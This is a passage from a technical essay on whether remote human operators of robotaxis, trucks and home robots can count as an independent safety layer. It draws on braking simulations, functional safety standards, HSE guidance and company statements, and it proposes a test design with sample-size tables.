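A stop command should work whatever the quality of the picture. Motional's operators, for example, can direct a car to stop while they assess an unusual scene. But a remote stop is too slow to replace onboard braking, and it requires the operator to be watching. With Waymo's median delay of 150 milliseconds each way, a car at 30 miles per hour travels 4 meters while the picture and the command are in transit, and it travels farther while the operator reacts.

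Permission to move should be narrower. It could cover only the road the operator can see, say the next 20 meters, and expire after a few seconds or when the picture freezes. The operator also needs to be able to answer "I cannot tell" instead of yes or no. That answer would keep the car stopped in front of the chain until the light improves or someone reaches it.

Under such rules, some robots will stay stuck longer. The company then has to send people out or leave lanes blocked, which puts it under pressure to accept weaker evidence.

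Pulling over also requires permission to move, even though companies describe it as a safe response. Interiano wrote that Aurora's trucks would pull safely off the freeway if an operator did not answer. This is sensible if the truck's sensors work, but if mud or glare keeps them from detecting a motorcyclist on the shoulder, the truck could hit the motorcyclist while pulling over. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco had a pedestrian underneath it when it began to pull over, so staying put would have been better.

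### When stopping is itself dangerous

A robot that stops on a railroad crossing or in a freeway lane is in danger from other traffic. Even on a city street, the driver behind may not react in time.

Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection and immediately brakes to a standstill. They took about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of a straight city street, each with one vehicle following another. The car in front braked at either 3.41 meters per second squared, which they consider realistic for an ordinary driver's emergency stop, or half that rate. The results below are given as ranges because they used two models of how the driver behind responds.

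| Reaction time of the driver behind | Scenes ending in a collision, firm braking | Scenes ending in a collision, gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These percentages are not crash rates, because every scene has a car close behind, many scenes are successive moments from the same pair of vehicles, and the simulation leaves out how often connections fail. Some ranges are also wide because the results depend heavily on the assumed driver. Brettin and colleagues argue from these results that rear-end collisions are plausible enough to include in a safety analysis, and the simulation supports that.

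Gentle braking protects the driver behind but makes the car more likely to hit something ahead. From 50 kilometers per hour, the car stops in about 28 meters at the firmer rate and 57 meters at the gentler one. In the simulated situation, nobody is steering or watching the road over those extra 29 meters.

Researchers at TUM have proposed a "free corridor" to make such stops safer. The display shows the path the car would follow if the connection failed, and the operator drives so that this path stays clear. This helps with obstacles the operator can see, but not with someone hidden behind a van, and it does not protect the driver following the car.

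Automatic emergency braking is not a substitute either, because it reduces the harm from an imminent collision but cannot choose a lane or bring a car to a sensible stopping place. Lane-keeping and similar assistance features need a driver to supervise them, which a remote driver cannot do once the connection is lost.

Robotaxis have more options than the car in this simulation because their software can drive on to a safer place. A camera fault may take away that advantage even when the connection still works. The robotaxi could then slow down gradually with its hazard lights on, if its remaining sensors cover the road ahead.

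Stopping a robot in a home can also injure someone. A two-legged humanoid that cuts power to its legs can fall on a child, and an arm that freezes with its gripper closed may keep a finger trapped. Each machine and task therefore needs its own definition of "stop", such as lowering the body to a stable position or opening the gripper.

### Speed and motion limits

Tesla and Waymo both restrict what a remote operator can make a car do. Tesla caps remote driving at 10 miles per hour, limits acceleration, and checks the connection and the vehicle's systems before accepting a command. It did not tell Markey whether it checks that the camera picture is current and clear.

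Waymo's tool for clearing a fast lane is more restrictive. It moves the car only a short distance at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles, and only specially trained operators can use it.

Low speed gives the operator more time to stop the car and pedestrians more time to step aside. Suppose an operator needs one second to react and the connection adds 0.3 seconds. At the firmer braking rate from the simulation, the car stops within about 9 meters from 10 miles per hour and 1.3 meters from 2 miles per hour. In a collision, the car carries one twenty-fifth as much energy at 2 miles per hour as at 10.

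A low speed gives the robot longer to look, so it may notice a few more hazards, but it does not make a hidden hazard visible. Mud on the lens, for example, blocks the view at any speed. The Tesla in Houston hit the tree stump at 2 miles per hour, so the low speed probably limited the damage but did not prevent the collision. In the worked example, a speed limit alone leaves the operator's conditional miss rate at 24%.

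Moving slowly can also prolong a car's exposure to other traffic. At 2 miles per hour, it takes about 11 seconds to cover 10 meters, which is a long time in a freeway lane. Even at that speed, the car can still crush someone lying in front of it.

### Protective sensors that act on their own

A separate protective sensor can stop a robot when both its perception software and its operator have missed something. Many warehouse vehicles carry a safety-rated laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across a flat area near the floor and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. If anything enters a preset zone, the scanner triggers a stop through its own safety circuit, without having to recognize the object or wait for the main computer. "Safety-rated" means the manufacturer has shown that dangerous failures are sufficiently rare. The scanner also monitors itself and stops the vehicle if it detects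 an internal fault.

A contact sensor is simpler. Pressure on a soft bumper changes an electrical signal, which stops the motors. Glare, darkness and frozen video don't affect it, but it acts only after the robot touches something, and the robot must then stop before the bumper is fully compressed. At the same firm braking rate, a car needs about 12 centimeters to stop from 2 miles per hour and almost 3 meters from 10, not counting any delay before the brakes act. Speed limits therefore help more when the robot also has a protective sensor, because they can bring the stopping distance within the sensor's reach.

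For the same reason, scanners suit delivery robots and slow recovery maneuvers better than ordinary driving. A car braking at that rate needs about 26 meters to stop from 30 miles per hour, and a zone that long would constantly contain parked cars, curbs and people on the sidewalk.

The sensor must also be separate in practice. Ultrasonic sensors on a delivery robot add little protection if their readings go only to the main perception software, which may discard them as noise. The software should not be able to switch off the protective stop, and neither should the operator, except under strict conditions. Otherwise, if the shared camera misses a person, the operator may see an empty lane and dismiss the scanner's stop as a false alarm.

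Scanners also have blind spots. A beam at shin height passes under a chain at knee height and over a child's hand on the floor. Dense fog can reflect enough light to trigger a stop, which is inconvenient but usually safer than missing a person.

The worked example shows how much such a sensor could add. Suppose picture warnings lead the operator to withhold permission in 80 of the 200 cases with a shared cause, and a protective sensor catches half of the hazards that nothing else has caught. The 80 and the half are invented numbers. The factors below are for the operator and the added measures together.

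| Added measure | Hazards nothing catches, every miss brings a request | Factor | Hazards nothing catches, 60% of misses bring a request | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 4.2 | 544 | 1.8 |
| Picture warnings | 160 | 6.3 | 496 | 2.0 |
| Protective sensor | 120 | 8.3 | 272 | 3.7 |
| Both | 80 | 12.5 | 248 | 4.0 |
| Perfect second view, for comparison | 50 | 20 | 430 | 2.3 |

When robots request help for only 60% of their misses, the imperfect sensor does better than a perfect second view because it also acts in the 400 cases that no operator sees. The assumed catch rate of one half would be far too high for a car at highway speed and may be too low for a slow delivery robot. A developer would have to measure this rate on the hazards that the robot and operator miss, since a sensor that reliably detects legs may rarely detect chains.

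It is harder to protect people from humanoids in this way. A scanner near the floor cannot detect a hand on a kitchen counter, and a robot that stopped whenever a person came within a meter could not pass anyone a cup. Limits on speed and force at each joint are more practical. A separate force limit could have acted on the sustained pressure of more than 100 newtons that Suh and colleagues recorded in simulation while the wrist camera was frozen. It would not protect someone from a knife or a pan of hot oil held by the robot, because either can injure with very little force.

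## When can the operator be counted as an independent safety layer?

Every risk reduction factor in the worked example is based on invented miss rates. A developer needs evidence to claim a real factor for its operators in a safety case, which is the documented argument that a robot is safe enough to deploy. The amount of evidence needed depends on what the developer claims the operators do.

### What companies and critics claim

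Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if an operator fails to respond to a request for any reason, Interiano wrote. Motional similarly says that remote assistance is not a failsafe. Neither company counts on operators to catch what the robot misses, so neither has to show that its operators' view is independent of the robot's. However, Aurora's requirement does not cover wrong answers. A truck that waits safely when nobody replies may still drive into a chain it failed to detect after an operator tells it that the lane is clear.

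Waymo calls its operators "a helpful safety redundancy," although it adds in the same letter to Markey that requests to them are not designed to help with real-time collision avoidance. Redundancy is a weaker claim than independence, since two people watching the same frozen picture are redundant but can both be misled by it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that redundant systems can be identical copies, whereas diverse ones differ in ways that make a shared failure less likely.

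Tesla writes that remote assistance plays "a critical part in supporting vehicle safety," but also that its software drives safely without that help. Its second center, in Palo Alto, adds redundancy if the Austin center has an outage, but doesn't protect against a bad camera image. Only Nuro mentions independent layers of protection. It lists technical controls, operating procedures, and monitoring and auditing of remote assistance, but does not say that operators catch hazards the robot has missed. None of these companies states outright that an operator's answer is an independent safeguard against hazards the robot misses.

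Koopman argues that remote assistants have a role in safety if their decisions can harm road users, whatever their job title and whether or not there is a steering wheel. Examples include deciding whether an object is a person or an optical effect, and whether a car can move after a crash that may have involved a pedestrian. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin supports this argument. The operator therefore belongs in the safety analysis as a possible cause of harm, but this does not make the operator a dependable backup. Koopman would hold the manufacturer responsible when its software accepts bad advice, and would hand the driving to a qualified human if the software cannot handle the situation.

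### What safety standards require

Functional safety is the safety that active electronic systems provide by responding to dangerous situations. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university course text, describes IEC 61508, the general standard, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for process plants such as refineries. ISO 26262 covers the electronics of road vehicles. Process plants are the closest precedent for remote operators because people there have long supervised equipment through its instruments.

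The first requirement is to search for shared causes. IEC (2003), the guidance to an earlier edition of IEC 61511, tells engineers to look for any single event that could defeat two protection layers, or one layer and the control system it backs up. It warns that a sensor shared by the control system and the safety system is very likely to introduce common-cause failures. Engineers can then separate the two systems, which is usually preferred, or include the shared cause in the risk calculation. Buying the second sensor from another manufacturer may achieve little if both sensors connect to the process in the same way, just as one dirty windshield can obscure the view of two different brands of camera.

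The guidance also warns against multiplying risk reduction factors. In its example, one shutdown system has a factor of about 3,300. Two such systems would not provide a factor of about 10 million, because they could share a technology, a specification or a maintenance error, and lightning could disable both. The guidance suggests adding a simpler system built from components that are as different as possible, although even that pair would probably provide somewhat less than the product of their factors.

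Documentation from the chipmaker Microchip lists four conditions for independent hardware:

- The elements use different approaches to achieve the same result.
- They use different types of equipment.
- They have no common part or service, such as a power supply, whose failure could dangerously disable them all.
- They have no common operating, maintenance or test procedures.

The last condition is easy to overlook. If a technician calibrates the robot's camera and the street camera against the same faulty map, both cameras can give the same wrong position for a pedestrian.

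ISO 26262 lets a developer split a demanding safety requirement between two elements. Each element can then meet a lower integrity level, provided that the two are independent. A robot maker that accepted a weaker pedestrian detector because an operator was available would be making a similar split, so the operator would need to be similarly independent of the detector.

#### Rules for crediting a person

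The strictest rules come from layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method that compares a plant's risk with the protection its safeguards provide. Chambers (2016) explains in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) would not credit an operator as an independent layer if they rely on the control system's own sensor and alarm, act through equipment that belongs to another layer, or have other demands on their time.

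A typical robotaxi operator could fail to qualify as an independent safety layer for three reasons. The car supplies both the picture and the request for help. The car's computer and brakes must also carry out any instruction. Finally, other cars may be waiting for help, for instance when a power cut darkens traffic signals across a city and many cars request it at once.

The 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England shows why HSE asks about the sensor. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* describes how a failed tank-level sensor kept its high-level alarm from reaching the operator. A safety switch then failed too, even though it was separate from the sensor, and the overflow and fire caused a loss of £1 billion. Chambers notes that tank-filling operations had relied on operators both to control the process and to reduce its risk, and that these operations later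 gained an electromechanical final layer.

A safeguard must be effective and auditable as well as independent. Chambers describes an effective layer as one that can "detect – think – do," and observes that claims about operators often cover only detection. A robot's operator also has to choose the right response to the hazard and get it to the robot in time. The developer has to keep records that prove this, and Koopman recommends auditable logs of who handled each remote interaction.

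HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets a threshold at a claimed risk reduction factor of 10. Up to that value, an operator's response to an alarm counts as a low-integrity function. Above it, the sensor, alarm, operator and equipment that carries out the response together count as a safety instrumented system and must meet the stricter requirements of IEC 61511. For a robot, this system would include the camera, the phone network, the screen and the brakes. The factor of 20 in the worked example would fall into this stricter class.

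These rules differ on partial dependence. Under the LOPA rules that Chambers describes, an operator who relies on the robot's cameras gets no credit as an independent layer, but the IEC guidance lets engineers include the shared cause in the calculation. The second approach suits robots better, because an operator watching the robot's video can catch some pedestrians that the software has misread. But it requires a measured conditional miss rate, which is how often the operator misses pedestrians that the software has misread. This rate cannot be obtained from IEC 61508, because the method in Part 6, as summarized by IEC (2010), quantifies hardware-related common-cause failures, not human errors in reading an image. Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers of autonomous vehicles not to assume that failures are independent, and to use experimental data on their correlation where possible.

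### What the audit of Waymo covered

Waymo (2025) announced that the testing and certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance and safety case programs. For remote assistance, the auditors reviewed training and working practices and spent several days watching operations at a site. They confirmed that Waymo followed the best practice of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. Waymo told Markey in its letter that the audit also covered cybersecurity and whether the operators' work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving.

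The other audit examined how Waymo manages its safety case, from writing a claim to identifying evidence for it. TÜV SÜD read policy documents, interviewed staff and checked the program against another of the consortium's best practices and an international standard, ISO 15026-2. This is useful because a company with a poor process could easily lose track of an untested assumption. But reviewing how a company handles its claims doesn't test whether a particular claim is true.

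Waymo may have compared the hazards its cars miss with those its operators miss, but it mentions no such comparison in its announcement or its letter. Motional told Markey that remote assistance had never caused or contributed to a crash or near miss. That is some evidence that its operators rarely give harmful advice, but it does not show how many of the car's mistakes they would catch.

The companies' routine checks leave the same gap. Tesla audits a random selection of help requests to see whether operators acted correctly, so the audit can't include cases where a car missed a hazard and didn't request help.

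### A test of the operator against the robot's misses

A test that could settle whether the operator is an independent safety layer starts with hazards the robot has missed. Testers need to identify these hazards from a source other than the robot's recordings, such as street cameras, a safety driver's reports or objects they have placed on a test track. Searching only the robot's video would make the operators seem better than they are, because it would reveal pedestrians the software had misread but not those a van had hidden from the camera.

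The testers replay each scene to a trained operator as it would have arrived, with the same delay, compression, detection boxes, question, choice of cameras and time limit. They mix in many safe scenes, because an operator who expects a hazard in every clip will search harder than usual. They also include hazards for which the robot correctly stopped, to measure how often operators wrongly clear the robot to move.

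A second operator sees the same scene with a second view, such as a street camera. A third knows everything about the scene, including where the hazard is. Each operator sees a scene only once, because they would remember the answer. If operators do badly with the usual view and well with the second one, the robot's cameras probably do not show the hazard. If only those with full knowledge do well, the second view does not show the hazard clearly enough or operators overlook it there. If even the fully informed operators send the robot forward, the problem is probably the question, the rules or the time limit.

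The test must include misses where the robot did not request an operator. Each of these counts as an operator miss in the main result unless something else would have brought an operator to the screen. The testers can still show these scenes to operators and report their answers separately, to find out how much a better request trigger would help.

Some companies already have part of what they need. Waymo explained in its letter that it trains its operators with playback of real events. May Mobility records its operators' screens and turns badly handled sessions into simulations. However, it does not keep the raw data it streams to them, so the recordings would show what the operator saw but not what compression had removed.

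Simulation can't replace tests with real equipment. Bloomfield and colleagues tested an automated golf cart whose lidar was supposed to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the lidar missed such an obstacle or misjudged its distance, and the team had to move the obstacle before the lidar could trigger the brakes. This problem had not occurred in their simulation.

### How many scenes are enough?

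If an operator's true conditional miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 5%, that chance first drops below 5% at 59 trials, so 59 trials with no misses support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. A claim that the rate is below 1% requires 299 trials with no misses. The table also shows how many trials are needed if the developer allows one or two misses.

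| Claimed conditional miss rate | Risk reduction factor | Trials needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Above 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 5% | Above 20 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | Above 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

In the worked example, the conditional miss rate is 24% even if every robot miss triggers a request. At that rate, operators would miss about 14 hazards in 59 trials, so the test would easily reveal a problem that does not show up in an average error rate.

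A test that allows no misses will often fail good operators, though. A team with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss. A test of 124 trials that allows up to two misses supports the same claim, and the same team has an 87% chance of passing it. The developer has to choose the test in advance, because adding trials after each miss until the result looked acceptable would make the stated confidence wrong.

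Random scenes do not count toward these totals, because they rarely include a robot miss. If the robot misses 1 hazard in 1,000, a random sample of 299 hazards would contain no robot misses about three quarters of the time. Collecting 59 robot misses would take about 59,000 hazards on average, which is one reason to stage some hazards.

Repeated clips of the same fault do not count as independent trials. Suppose a developer has 300 clips from only 20 separate faults, such as 15 clips from each of 20 muddy lenses. If operators tend to catch or miss all the clips of a given fault, the test amounts to about 20 trials. Twenty trials without a miss only support a miss rate below 14%. Showing one scene to 59 operators has a similar weakness, because it measures how much operators differ but covers only one hazard.

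A low conditional miss rate shows that operators are useful, but not that they are independent. To show independence, testers also need the operators' miss rate on similar hazards that the robot detected, and the two rates should match. This comparison is close to the ratio that Ghanem proposes for software checkers. Showing that two small rates are nearly equal can take far more than 59 trials. A developer can often avoid the comparison by using the conditional miss rate in its calculation, because that rate already includes the effect of any shared causes.

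The result applies only to the software version whose misses the testers collected. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that classifies computer traffic as normal sessions or attacks. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously classified correctly. They warn that retraining an object detector could create a new common failure if the detector had been compensating for a weakness in the lidar. Updating a robot's software could likewise remove misses that operators usually catch and introduce ones that they cannot see. The developer would need to collect the new version's misses and test operators on those.

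### Full, partial or no credit

A developer should set the operator's safety credit separately for each type of hazard, because operators can be excellent at handling one type and useless at handling another. A pool of 59 trials with only three blind-zone cases provides almost no evidence of how well operators handle blind zones.

**No credit** means a risk reduction factor of 1. It applies if the operator's view does not show the hazard, if nobody would be looking, or if the operator's response would come too late. It also applies until the developer has tested that type of hazard.

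**Partial credit** means using the upper 95% limit on the conditional miss rate from the test, counting unrequested cases as misses. In line with HSE's practice, the risk reduction factor should not exceed 10 unless the whole chain from camera to brakes meets the stricter requirements.

**Full credit** means using the operator's ordinary miss rate with a good view. It requires a second view that shows the hazard, and something other than the robot's low confidence must bring up that view. The test must also show that operators do about as well on hazards the robot missed as on similar hazards it detected. HSE's threshold applies too.

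| Type of hazard | Credit with only the robot's view | What could raise the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Person behind a van or in a blind zone | None | A tested second view from another position |
| Cyclist in glare, fog or darkness | None if the picture shows nothing, partial if tests show that operators recognize faint shapes | A tested sensor that works in those conditions |
| Hazard missing from a frozen or old picture | None | A separate, current camera feed |
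| Pedestrian in a clear image whom the software misreads, with a request | Partial | A tested second view that opens regardless of the robot's doubt |
| The same pedestrian, without a request | None | A trigger that does not depend on the robot's perception |
| Hazard that needs a response within about a second | None | Nothing the operator can do, so the robot needs onboard protection |
| Finger or object hidden by a robot's hand | None | A tested camera on the other side of the hand, with time to stop |

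The developer can credit a freeze alarm or a protective scanner separately, but should not count the same protection again as part of the operator's credit. If a robot has correctly stopped for a hazard, the developer should give the operator no credit for agreeing with it, and should add to the calculation the risk that the operator wrongly clears the robot to proceed.

In the worked example with requests for 60% of the robot's misses, the operator can be credited for only 480 of the 1,000 misses, those that bring a request and leave the hazard in clear view. Limiting the factor for these to 10 instead of 20 would add 24 joint misses to the earlier 544 and leave the overall factor at about 1.8, because most of the remaining risk comes from hazards the operator could not have seen.
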